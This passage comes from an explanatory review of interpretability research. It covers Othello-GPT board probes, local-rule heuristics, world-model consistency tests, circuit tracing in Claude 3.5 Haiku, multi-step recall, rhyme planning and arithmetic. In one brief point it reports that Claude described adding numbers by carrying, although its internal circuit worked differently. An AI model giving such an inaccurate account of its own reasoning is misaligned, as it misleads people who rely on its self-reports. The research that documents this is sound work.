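Here *x* is the list of activations at a layer, *v* is the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square, and *α* sets the size of the edit. Flipping a disc this way left an average of 0.10 errors in the predicted moves, compared with 2.72 without the edit. The method could also remove a disc, which left an average of 0.02 errors, whereas Li and colleagues had tested only changes of colour.

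The linear result largely answers Mitchell's objection, because a linear probe is too simple to reconstruct the flips from a list of moves, and the edits no longer depend on a search. Mitchell writes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that the result prompted a rethink, and that it became even more impressive after Mitchell and collaborators tried and failed to disprove it. The claim that the representation is essentially nonlinear was wrong, but correcting it strengthened the evidence that the network represents the board.

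Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg also found a direction for discs that the latest move had flipped. Editing along it reduced the average error from 1.69 to 0.49, a clear effect but weaker than editing the colours directly.

Their results also show that, from about the middle of the game, the network often identified the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the one where probes could first read the whole board. The network may therefore have simpler ways to find legal moves when few squares are empty. Editing the board representation still worked in the second half of the game, with 0.11 errors instead of 1.99. This shows that the network uses the representation, but it may also use other information. How the network computes the board, and whether the result counts as a world model, is a separate dispute.

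Cao and colleagues extended linear probing from the board to the rules. Their probes distinguished legal moves from illegal ones and separated three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, trapping no discs, and playing a move that only the opponent could make. This is less surprising than finding the board, because the network was trained to favour legal moves and its final step is itself a linear readout. They have not yet tested whether editing the network's activations along the directions the probes found makes it break the rules.

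### How much is a probe's score worth?

A simple probe can score highly just by reading information that is obvious from the input. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) therefore propose an extra condition for a learned representation, that no equally simple function can read the same information directly from the input. In Othello, a weighted sum over the moves is enough to tell whether a square is empty, so reading "empty" from the activations is little evidence of a learned representation. Disc colours are a better test because they depend on which discs have been flipped.

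Garg turned this idea into a measurement in October 2026. It compares a probe's score with two reference points. The floor is the accuracy that a classifier can reach from a simple description of the input, without using the network. The ceiling is the accuracy that the full input allows, which for Othello is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. The probe's result is then the share of the room between them that it recovers:

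share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg's strictest baseline for Othello used the board as it would look if discs never flipped. For each square, a classifier received whether anyone had placed a disc there, which player had done so, and how many moves ago. It predicted the square's actual state with an accuracy of about 0.80. Much of that accuracy came from empty squares, which were easy and made up about 46 per cent of the total. On occupied squares, the classifier was right 64 per cent of the time (0.46 + 0.54 × 0.64 ≈ 0.8).

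Garg then trained new probes on Othello-GPT:

| Probe | Accuracy | Floor | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, black/white/empty | 0.74 | 0.80 | (0.74 − 0.80) / 0.20 = −0.30 |
| Nonlinear, black/white/empty | 0.89 | 0.80 | (0.89 − 0.80) / 0.20 = 0.45 |
| Linear, mine/theirs/empty | 0.986 | 0.81 | (0.986 − 0.81) / 0.19 ≈ 0.93 |

Garg reports the last figure as 92 per cent, and the small difference comes from rounding the floor.

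The linear black/white probe does worse than a baseline classifier that ignores both the network and the flips, so its 74 per cent accuracy is no evidence that the network tracks the board. The mine/theirs probe does far better than the baseline for its labels. Even if all its errors were on occupied squares, it would be right on about 97 per cent of those squares, compared with 65 per cent for the baseline.

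Garg also gave linear probes the placement information and the activations together. Compared with placement alone, adding the activations raised accuracy by 18 percentage points for "mine" and "theirs" but did not improve it for black and white. The network must therefore contain information about the flips beyond what the placement of discs provides.

The 45 per cent for the nonlinear probe should not count against the 2022 result, because Garg trained each probe on only about 4,700 positions, fewer than in the original work, and treats the scores as lower bounds. The 98.3 per cent accuracy that Li and colleagues reported would close about nine tenths of the gap between the same baseline and perfect accuracy. However, that baseline uses no information about flips. Adding rough rules for guessing them would raise the baseline and reduce the credit given to the network.

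The same method gives mixed results for claims that Llama 2 represents geography. Worldwide, probes on the model explain 88 to 91 per cent of the variation in places' coordinates, while the spelling of place names alone explains 61 per cent. For places in New York City, the probes explain 22 to 36 per cent and spelling explains 33 per cent, so these scores are not evidence of an internal map of the city.

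### Do other language models learn the same thing?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models (GPT-2, T5, BART, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5) on the same collections of games. The largest had about 7 billion parameters. They tested each model with and without earlier training on ordinary text.

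After training on the full set of random games, every model predicted an illegal move less than 0.1 per cent of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent. Earlier training on text often made the game harder to learn. After training on 200,000 games, for example, Llama 2 made illegal moves 33 per cent of the time if it had trained on text first and 17 per cent if it had not.

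Yuan and Søgaard wanted to avoid the weaknesses of probes, so they compared the models with each other instead of with the board. They took the final-layer activations, *F*₁ and *F*₂, of two models on the same games and looked for a linear map *W* that brings *WF*₁ as close as possible to *F*₂. They searched for the map in two ways, once using matching positions from the two models and once without them. They measured how closely *WF*₁ and *F*₂ pointed in the same direction, and the similarity scores ranged from 69 to 97 per cent.

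This method covers models of very different sizes and designs. It also never trains anything on the correct boards, so the results can't come from a probe that learned to work out the board itself. Yuan and Søgaard also found example positions in which the square with the internal code most similar to the predicted move's was right next to that move on the board. This suggests the models learn some of the board's geometry from the moves alone.

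But two models' activations can be similar without representing the board. Models that read the same moves and predict similar continuations also have other information in common, such as the latest move, the stage of the game and the predictions themselves. Similarity in the final layer is especially weak evidence of a board, because that layer's activations feed directly into the prediction.

The models in the comparison had also trained on only 20,000 games, and on random games they predicted illegal moves 27 to 38 per cent of the time. BART and Mistral reached the highest similarity, 97 per cent, but each was wrong about a third of the time, so what they shared was not a reliable grasp of which moves are legal.

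Yuan and Søgaard call their results considerably stronger evidence than those of the earlier studies. The results are stronger evidence that different language models can learn to make legal moves and end up with similar activations, but weaker evidence that a network represents the board and uses it, because Yuan and Søgaard neither read the colours of the discs from their models nor edited them.

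## Is the Othello network's board a world model or a collection of local rules?

The editing experiments showed that Othello-GPT uses a representation of the board to predict moves. They left open how the network computes the board from the list of moves, and whether it could use the board for anything else. Both questions matter because a world model should represent the rules of a domain as well as its current state.

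### One neuron's rule

In 2024 four student researchers published *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*. A heuristic is a local rule that holds in many cases but does not implement the general procedure. *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* treats the report as a serious complication for the claim that the network learned a world model.

The students studied the network's neurons. Each layer has 2,048 of them, and each neuron computes a weighted sum of the activations it receives. If the sum is high enough, the neuron fires, which adds a fixed pattern to the activations. That pattern can shift the network's representation of particular squares towards "mine" or "yours".

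*How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a case study from the same project, traces a neuron in the second layer. Roughly, if a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron shifts B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". These four squares lie in a line running in from the edge of the board. A disc on A4 often captures the discs next to it, and since it is then the other player's turn, the captured discs count as "yours". The rule doesn't need to check whether D4 is occupied, because the game starts with a disc there.

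Suppose that Black plays A4:

| B4 | C4 | D4 | Effect of the move on this line | What the neuron does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | White | Black | B4 and C4 turn black | Fires, correctly shifting all three towards "yours" |
| Black | White | Black | None, because the move traps discs on another line | Fires, wrongly shifting C4 towards "yours" |
| Empty | White | Black | None, because the move traps discs on another line | Stays silent |

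In a sample of 50 games, the neuron did not fire in the six where B4 or C4 was empty. It fired wrongly in seven games where at least one of those squares should have been "mine", but later layers corrected the mistake by the fifth layer. A first-layer neuron provides the check on B4 by suppressing the rule unless attention heads have detected B4 earlier in the list of moves. In the position the case study examines most closely, the rule accounted for only 20 to 25 per cent of the shift in how the network represented C4, so other neurons must have contributed the rest.

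The rule applies only to these squares, so a similar line elsewhere on the board needs its own neurons. The students' best guess was that the network adds up many such rules, some of which contradict each other. They found something similar in how the network gets from the board to the legal moves. There are 1,036 arrangements of discs along a line that make some move legal. For about three quarters of these, the middle and later layers had a neuron that fired almost exactly when that arrangement, or another allowing the same move, was on the board.

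The report's title makes a stronger claim than its text. The students called it an interim report and wrote that they could not rule out a single succinct algorithm operating alongside the rules.

### How much do short rules explain?

Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, automated the search for such rules. Two of the five authors also worked on the 2024 report. For each neuron they fitted a decision tree, which predicts the neuron's activation from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions about the board, with at most four questions on any path. In layer 5, the sixth of eight (numbering starts at zero), the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activation for each of 913 of the 2,048 neurons.

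They then replaced the well-explained neurons with the trees that explained them, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. Removing the neurons instead made performance drop sharply, which shows only that the neurons matter. The replacement shows that the trees capture most of what those neurons contribute.

A more specific test gave weaker results. For each of the 60 playable squares, Singh and colleagues picked two three-square patterns that make a move there legal, one diagonal and one along a row or column. They removed the neurons that should detect one pattern, then measured the move's probability in positions containing that pattern but not the other. The probability fell by an average of 5.7 percentage points, compared with 3.1 points in control positions containing only the other pattern.

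The contrast with the controls was greater for very large drops in probability. Outside the 12 squares around the centre, the move's probability fell below 1 per cent of its original value in 7.7 per cent of target positions and 0.8 per cent of controls. But even outside those 12 squares, it fell below a tenth of its original value in only 34 per cent of target positions. Singh and colleagues conclude that the network has other ways of predicting legal moves, which they have not found. Some of the remaining probability may simply come from positions where a third line also made the move legal, since they don't describe filtering these out.

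More than half the neurons in layer 5 have no good short description. Some may follow rules with more than four conditions, and others may work only in groups. *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) offers evidence of a more global mechanism. Singh and colleagues describe it as circuits that carry changes of ownership across a game's moves, and they say it is not rule-based.

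That label is a little misleading, because Maar also defines a set of rules and compares neurons' activations when each rule is true and when it is false. Each rule is true when a given number of discs must flip in a given direction before the line reaches a particular square held by the other player. The same template covers every square and direction, so it is much closer to the real rule of Othello than the A4 neuron's shortcut is.

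### Could local rules be a good algorithm?

A person follows a game of Othello by updating the board after every move, which takes up to 60 steps in a row. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it cannot do this. At each point in the list of moves, a layer can use only what lower layers computed at earlier points. If the network finishes the board for move 20 in its sixth layer, only the seventh and eighth layers can use that board at move 21, which is too late to build the next board from it. The network therefore has to work out each board largely from scratch, with many checks running in parallel.

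Under this limit, the A4 rule is a reasonable first step. The second layer has little reliable information about the colours of B4 and C4, because a square's colour is harder to work out than whether it is occupied. A rough guess that later layers correct may be better than waiting for information that would arrive too late.

Many local checks can together amount to a general algorithm. All 1,036 arrangements of discs that make a move legal follow from one sentence in the rules of Othello. A short program for finding legal moves would check them one by one, and if a machine ran all those checks at once, its activity would look like a collection of unrelated rules.

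The number of rules does not settle whether the network has a world model. A more informative test would be whether a short description could generate them all, which it could if every rule had a counterpart on each similar line of the board. The evidence so far is mixed. The detectors for legal moves cover most of the arrangements, but the A4 rule ignores colour and would not belong in any exact procedure. "Bag of heuristics" fairly describes many of the parts, but that does not refute the claim that together they track the board.

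### Does the network treat the same position alike?

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested networks only by their output. They first showed that legal next moves are weak evidence of a world model. Their example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which play continues until the board is full. A model that picks columns at random would make a legal move on more than 99 per cent of boards, although it keeps no record of the board.

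Their two measures therefore use longer continuations. Sequence compression tests whether the model allows the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. For example, going north and then east can lead to the same street corner as going east and then north, and the routes onward are then identical. Sequence distinction tests whether, for two sequences that lead to different states, the model correctly identifies which continuations are possible after one but not the other.

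They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between intersections in Manhattan, using places from taxi records. One network learned from shortest routes, another from routes that were shortest after random changes to the street distances, and a third from random walks. They also tested detours by replacing some of the network's turns with random legal ones. The compression and distinction scores below run from 0 to 1. The distinction score is the share of distinguishing continuations that the network recognised.

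| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction | Valid routes, no detours | 10% of turns replaced | 50% of turns replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | About 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered distances | About 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | About 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% | 97% |

Replacing even 1 per cent of turns cut the shortest-route network's share of valid routes from 99 to 69 per cent. Its training routes averaged about 40 tokens, so roughly a third of routes would include a detour at that rate. About that share failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route invalid.

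Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed the street map implied by each network's directions, adding a false street only when a route made no sense without one. The map from the random-walk network had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. When the researchers added random errors to correct directions at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain the network's map.

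The random-walk network, whose nonsensical map is the paper's main illustration, handled detours very well. The networks whose performance collapsed had trained only on efficient routes, so any detour was unlike their training data. An inconsistent map can cause failures, but how often it does depends on the network's training data.

The compression measure is also strict, since one disagreement among 30 sampled continuations counts as a failure. But Vafa and colleagues found that the number of samples made little difference, so strict scoring probably does not explain the low results.

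The contrast was even sharper between the two original Othello networks. The one trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, and only 5 per cent of its games stayed legal when 10 per cent of its moves were replaced with random legal ones. The one trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on distinction, and at least 96 per cent of its games stayed legal however many moves were replaced.

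The network that passed, Othello-GPT, is the one with the local rules, so local rules can produce a nearly consistent board. But the test has a gap, because the boards used to test compression were only those that at least two of 1,000 random games had reached. These were presumably mostly early positions, although the continuations ran to the end of the game.

Cao and colleagues conclude that legal moves and readable boards "can both be near-perfect" in a network that is probably memorising patterns. The championship network is a poor example, because it did clearly worse than Othello-GPT on both measures. These older measures showed its weakness but made it look much smaller than it was.

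### What does the network assume about a new task?

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested how networks generalise when they learn something new. They fine-tuned each network on a small set of examples whose answers depended only on the underlying state, then looked at its answers to other inputs. They repeated this with many sets. A network that relies on a world model should give matching answers to inputs with the same state and unrelated answers to inputs with different states.

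Their main example comes from the history of astronomy. Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Newton's law of gravity explains the ellipses and also solves many other problems. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, and then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. The correct law is:

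F ∝ m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. They used a program to search for the formula that best fitted the network's predictions. It found a different one in each of five samples. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which distance plays no part. A simple statistical method that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

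*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. The 2025 set-up cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each as a separate token, so at the start of training the network had no information that neighbouring intervals were close together. A linear probe on the trained network's token codes explained only 86 per cent of the variation in the true coordinates, and a network that represents distances poorly can hardly compute gravity.

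Liu and colleagues trained new transformers on exact coordinates for a single planet, with random noise added. What the networks learned depended on how many past positions they received as input. With 100 positions, linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly but explained only about 90 per cent of the variation in force. With two positions, the probes recovered the force almost perfectly but the ellipse less well.

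A network that can see a long stretch of an orbit can therefore predict the rest by fitting an ellipse, without calculating the force. The ellipse-fitting networks also made more accurate predictions. The original failure seems to have come more from a training task and data format that did not require Newton's law than from an inability to learn physics. But Liu and colleagues relied on probes and did not repeat the fine-tuning test, so they have not shown that their "Newtonian" network would generalise any better.

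The 2025 results on Othello were also poor. Vafa and colleagues used a newly trained transformer and gave each board a random label of 0 or 1. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, the network scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An identical network with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so training on the game had improved neither score.

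The Othello-trained network was especially likely to confuse boards with the same legal next moves. It scored 0.46 at telling these apart, compared with 0.63 for boards with different legal moves. This makes sense because training rewards only the prediction, and boards with the same legal moves require the same one. The network can therefore make that prediction without distinguishing them.

The test covers a small part of the game, since all its openings rearranged the same ten moves. It also sets an unusual standard, because a good Othello player who saw lists of moves labelled 0 and 1 would have no particular reason to guess that the labels depended on the final board rather than the order of the moves. A low score shows that the network does not generalise from the board by default, but it may still represent the board.

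Othello training helped a great deal on more natural tasks. When Vafa and colleagues trained the networks to judge which colour had more discs, the Othello-trained transformer was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for one without Othello training. When the networks had to judge whether Black had more discs in the top or bottom half of the board, the figures were 97 and 86 per cent. The Othello-trained network had learned information about the board that was useful for other questions, but it needed further training to use it.

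### Causal, abstract and efficient to use

Mitchell proposes in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* that a world model should capture something causal about the world, be abstract rather than a large set of statistical associations, and be efficient to use for relevant tasks. One example is an orrery, a mechanical model of the solar system from which anyone can read off where the planets will be. If the students are right, Mitchell thinks Othello-GPT is more like Ptolemy's system of circles upon circles, which predicted the planets' positions fairly well but was cumbersome.

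Othello-GPT meets the **causal** criterion, as Mitchell accepts, because editing the board in its activations changes its predicted moves in the right way. Singh and colleagues add that the network seems to have no second copy of the board. After they removed the directions their probes used from the activations, newly trained linear probes did no better than chance.

It is less clear whether the board is **abstract**. Mitchell objects that the network could not adapt to a ten-by-ten board. That is true, but the network has no outputs for the extra squares, so the failure is little evidence about how it computes the board. The compression test is fairer, and it shows that the network reduces many different histories to one position. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) also reports structure shared between the directions for different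 squares, which 64 separate probes would miss. However, rules like the A4 neuron's are specific to particular squares. The network has an abstract representation of the position, but perhaps not of the rules that produce it.

The board is **efficient to use** for predicting legal moves, since the later layers can read each square from a simple direction. The fine-tuning results suggest that it is not efficient for other questions. An orrery built to show the planets' positions can also be used immediately to find when two of them will line up, but Othello-GPT would need training even to output which player is ahead.

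Other definitions are less strict. Li and colleagues (2025) propose that a network uses a world model if its computation passes through a simplified state of the world that is enough to determine its output. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner that turns a camera image into a position on a floor plan and steers by the plan. The definition does not require the robot to work out its position elegantly, so a board assembled from local rules could also qualify. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) goes further and describes Othello-GPT as learning an internal model of the game's rules as well as its board.

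The evidence supports the claim about the board much better than the claim about the rules. Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation. The heuristics report did not overturn that finding, but it weakened the stronger claim that the network had discovered a compact, general version of Othello that it could apply to anything involving the board.

### From one board game to language

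Neither result transfers easily to LLMs. The two original Othello networks had the same design, but only one tracked the board consistently, because they were trained on different games. If a conclusion about one Othello network can be wrong about another, it is weak evidence about a model trained on ordinary text.

The differences in scale could also make LLMs either more or less likely than Othello-GPT to learn a world model. Othello-GPT has 25 million parameters for a single game, which leaves plenty of room for rules about particular squares. An LLM has to fit a great many subjects into its weights, which might favour more general rules or might leave many subjects only roughly represented.

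Vafa and colleagues also tested LLMs in 2024, none of them reasoning models, using puzzles about how three people are seated. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the seating. But when two sets of clues left the same seatings possible, it judged further clues consistently in only 21 per cent of tests. Each test used five further clues, and one disagreement was enough to fail it, so a model that was consistent on 73 per cent of clues would get about the same score (0.73⁵ ≈ 0.21) if its errors were independent.

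In a 2025 experiment, three reasoning models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were given a planet's positions at 450 moments and the strength of the gravitational force at ten of them. The prompt did not say that these ten numbers measured force, and the models mostly filled in the missing values badly. All three can state Newton's law when asked, so their failure shows only that they did not recognise where to apply it.

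## What happens inside full-size language models when they solve multi-step problems?

Vafa and colleagues judged LLMs only by their answers. Looking inside an LLM is harder than looking inside Othello-GPT because nobody has a list of what the LLM ought to represent, so researchers have to find the relevant internal quantities before they can test whether the model uses them. In March 2025, Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for doing both, and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024.

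### How researchers trace a circuit

Single neurons in an LLM are hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activation that respond to one recognisable thing. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* describes a feature in an earlier Claude model that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in English text, in other languages and in pictures. When researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model described its own physical form as the bridge.

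In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a second network that uses such features to imitate the output of the LLM's neurons. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token. Replacing the neurons with these features gives a "replacement model" that people can read more easily.

For each prompt, the researchers add correction terms to cancel the replacement's errors, and they hold the attention heads' choices of where to look fixed. The direct effect of one feature on another is then a simple product:

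effect = *a* × *w*

Here *a* is the activation of the first feature and *w* is the strength of its connection to the second. If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 3 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature has a strength of 0.5, it adds 1.5 to that feature's input. A graph of all these effects can have millions of arrows, even for a short prompt, so a program removes the weak ones. The smaller graph has about a tenth as many features and explains about 20 per cent less of the behaviour.

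The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original LLM. To test it, researchers suppress or boost features in the original LLM and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

In a small 18-layer model, the replacement model, run without corrections, chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80 per cent confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report that they gained satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried with Claude 3.5 Haiku, and that even on those they captured only a small fraction of the mechanism. Because the published cases are successes, they can prove that a mechanism exists but not that it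 is common.

The method also cannot explain why attention moves information from one place to another. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the graph traces the prediction "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but does not show the induction head that found it. The method therefore leaves much of in-context learning unexplained.

### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a direct link between the two cities. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". They also found a direct path from Dallas to "Austin".

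Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it give answers that were not capitals. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt that mentioned Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", although its prompt still said Dallas.

A memorised link from Dallas to Austin cannot produce "Sacramento", so the later part of the network must take a state as input and return its capital. The edit corresponds to flipping a disc in Othello-GPT, but it worked on a model that was not built for the experiment.

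*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar circuit in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B without training a second network. Small sets of ordinary neurons mapped the city to its state, and changing their activity changed the answer. The two steps therefore also occur in a model other than Claude and are not an artefact of the replacement model.

### How often does two-step recall work?

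A year before the Dallas study, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues tested many prompts of this kind in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024). One was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", which requires the model to identify the singer, Stevie Wonder, first. They checked whether mentioning the song increased the model's internal recall of Wonder, and whether increasing that recall made the model use its stored information about his mother.

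Researchers found signs of the two-step path in more than 80 per cent of prompts for some types of relation. On average, though, the evidence was substantial only for the first step. Larger models were better at the first step but not at the second.

*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites later work with a similar result, in which models retrieved the intermediate fact but their higher layers often did not use it. This may be because the higher layers do not store the second fact, as the grokked networks of Wang, Yue and colleagues suggest.

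That might also explain why, in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models fine-tuned on invented facts could not combine two of them but could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. Pretraining may have stored the real fact in more than one place, because ordinary text uses it in many ways.

Newer models are much better at the whole task. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions such as which element's atomic number equals Tesla's age at death (he died at 86, so the answer is radon). The models had to answer immediately, without a chain of thought. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored below 5 per cent.

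| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

For the two newer models, the prompt ended with filler, a count from 1 to 300. This raised Gemini's two-step score from 46 to 60 per cent, presumably because the extra tokens let the network do more computation. Gemini's normal reasoning cannot be switched off, so Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any answer that came with visible reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that some hidden reasoning went undetected. On four-step questions, every model scored at or near chance.

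Language models do worse on multi-step problems when one step depends on the result of another. Gemini got 89 per cent of questions right when it had to add two remembered numbers, which it can look up in parallel. When it also had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum, its score fell to 36 per cent. Wang and colleagues' small networks also did better at comparing two facts than at following a chain of them.

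In *ImplicitHop*, Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026) tested how well versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron could combine remembered facts with reasoning switched off. To rule out simple ignorance, they used a chain of facts only if the model could answer each link separately. The models combined two facts 37 to 64 per cent of the time, and four facts at most 12 per cent of the time.

When the prompt contained the facts instead, with invented names and among 16 decoy chains, all three models combined two facts every time and three facts at least 94 per cent of the time. So they can follow a short chain, but often fail to recall one fact after another from their own weights. Even with the facts in the prompt, accuracy fell on longer chains, and the best model was right 29 per cent of the time at six steps.

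Smaller models struggle with much simpler problems. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports tests of base models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. Each prompt gave three people's birth years, named someone else born in the same year as each of them, and asked for the birth year of one of these other people. No model reliably beat guessing, although the largest transformers reached about 50 per cent accuracy, compared with 33 per cent by chance, when no other text surrounded the question.

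Language models do perform two-step recall, and they have become much better at it since 2024. They still do it unreliably, and a model that answers the Dallas question correctly in two steps may fail on the next question of the same form.

### Does a model plan its rhymes?

An LLM writes one token at a time, so it could write a line of verse without looking for a rhyme until the end. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

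Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. They also influenced the model's choice of "like", a word leading up to the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, they inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended its line with the inserted word 70 per cent of the time.

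This is better evidence of planning than a probe could give. A probe could predict the future tokens of a network that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6, even though that network needs no plan. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, therefore count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a later word causes it to write that word and also shapes the words that lead up to it.

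They tested both on Alibaba's Qwen-3 models with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" here, the model must already represent the word that follows, "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a", while the 14-billion-parameter model usually wrote "an" where it was needed. Suppressing the "accountant" features made correct answers less likely. Boosting such features fivefold made the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models more likely to write the right article in cases they had got wrong, so these models already had part of the mechanism.

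Rhymes gave a weaker result. The larger Qwen models rhymed more than half of their couplets and often represented a rhyme in advance, but the rhyme did not shape the words before it as "rabbit" had in Claude. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that a feature for words that rhyme with "night" was active at the line break in Google's Gemma 2 9B, while a similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B was not.

*Where's the Plan?* (2026) compared Gemma 3 models from 1 to 27 billion parameters and found that larger ones held more information at the line break about the coming rhyme. That comparison used only probes, so it does not show that the models use the information. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Some LLMs plan a line ahead some of the time, which is enough to refute the claim that predicting one token at a time rules out planning.

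### Adding 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 by two routes at once. One route estimates the sum, with features for "about 36" and "about 60" leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the exact last digit from a stored rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

A rough estimate within 4 of the true sum is enough to pick out the right answer, because numbers ending in 5 are ten apart. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, which has the right tens digit but the last digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, which doesn't fit a similarly simple explanation.

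The model also uses the last-digit rule outside sums written with a plus sign. Lindsey and colleagues found it using the rule when it had to supply the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year for that journal is the volume number plus 1,959, so the answer is 1995. When they swapped in the rule for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

The model can also use a sum as an intermediate result. The features for 4 + 5 normally lead the model to write 9. In (4 + 5) × 3, when other features detected that a multiplication followed, the model used the 9 in the next step and wrote 27.

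When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude said it had added the ones and carried the 1, as taught in school. This matches how people describe addition in writing, but Claude's own circuit had computed the sum differently. This result doesn't show whether a chain of thought written before the answer is any more reliable.

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had reached a more sceptical conclusion from similar evidence. They tested four base models, including the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, on arithmetic problems with two numbers. In the smaller Llama, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and later layers were enough to produce most of the correct answers. For 226 − 68, one of these neurons fires because the answer lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the score of every number in that range. If other neurons favoured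 answers ending in 8, only 158, 168 and 178 would fit both conditions, and further neurons could single out 158.

Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91 per cent of the important neurons into such rules. Disabling one type of rule cut accuracy on the sums it applied to by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and reduced accuracy on other sums by less. They concluded that LLMs use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. When the model made mistakes, it had applicable rules, but they gave too little support to the right answer.

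Ameisen and colleagues say their findings broadly agree, so the two groups differ more over how to describe the facts than over the facts themselves. The word "heuristics" suits the rough ranges, but the last-digit rule is exact for any two whole numbers and is part of any correct method. McCracken and colleagues also explain modular addition, which small networks do almost perfectly, as narrowing down candidates with several partial rules. Kantamneni and Tegmark, whom Ameisen and colleagues cite, found the "Clock" method's circular codes in LLMs too.

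The stronger objection is that the method does not extend to longer numbers. Estimating a sum to within 4 is easy for a two-digit sum but very hard for a 20-digit one. Nikankin and colleagues used only numbers up to 1,000, each a single token, so their models had no separate digits to line up in columns. They acknowledge that models that read one digit at a time might work differently.

### Which training documents matter?

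Circuits show how a model uses what it has learned, but not which training documents it learned it from. In 2024 Laura Ruis and colleagues investigated this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They used influence functions, which estimate how much the probability of an answer would change if a given document had counted for more or less in training. They compared factual questions with three kinds of simple mathematics problem, using models of 7 and 35 billion parameters and 2.5 billion tokens of the models' pretraining text.

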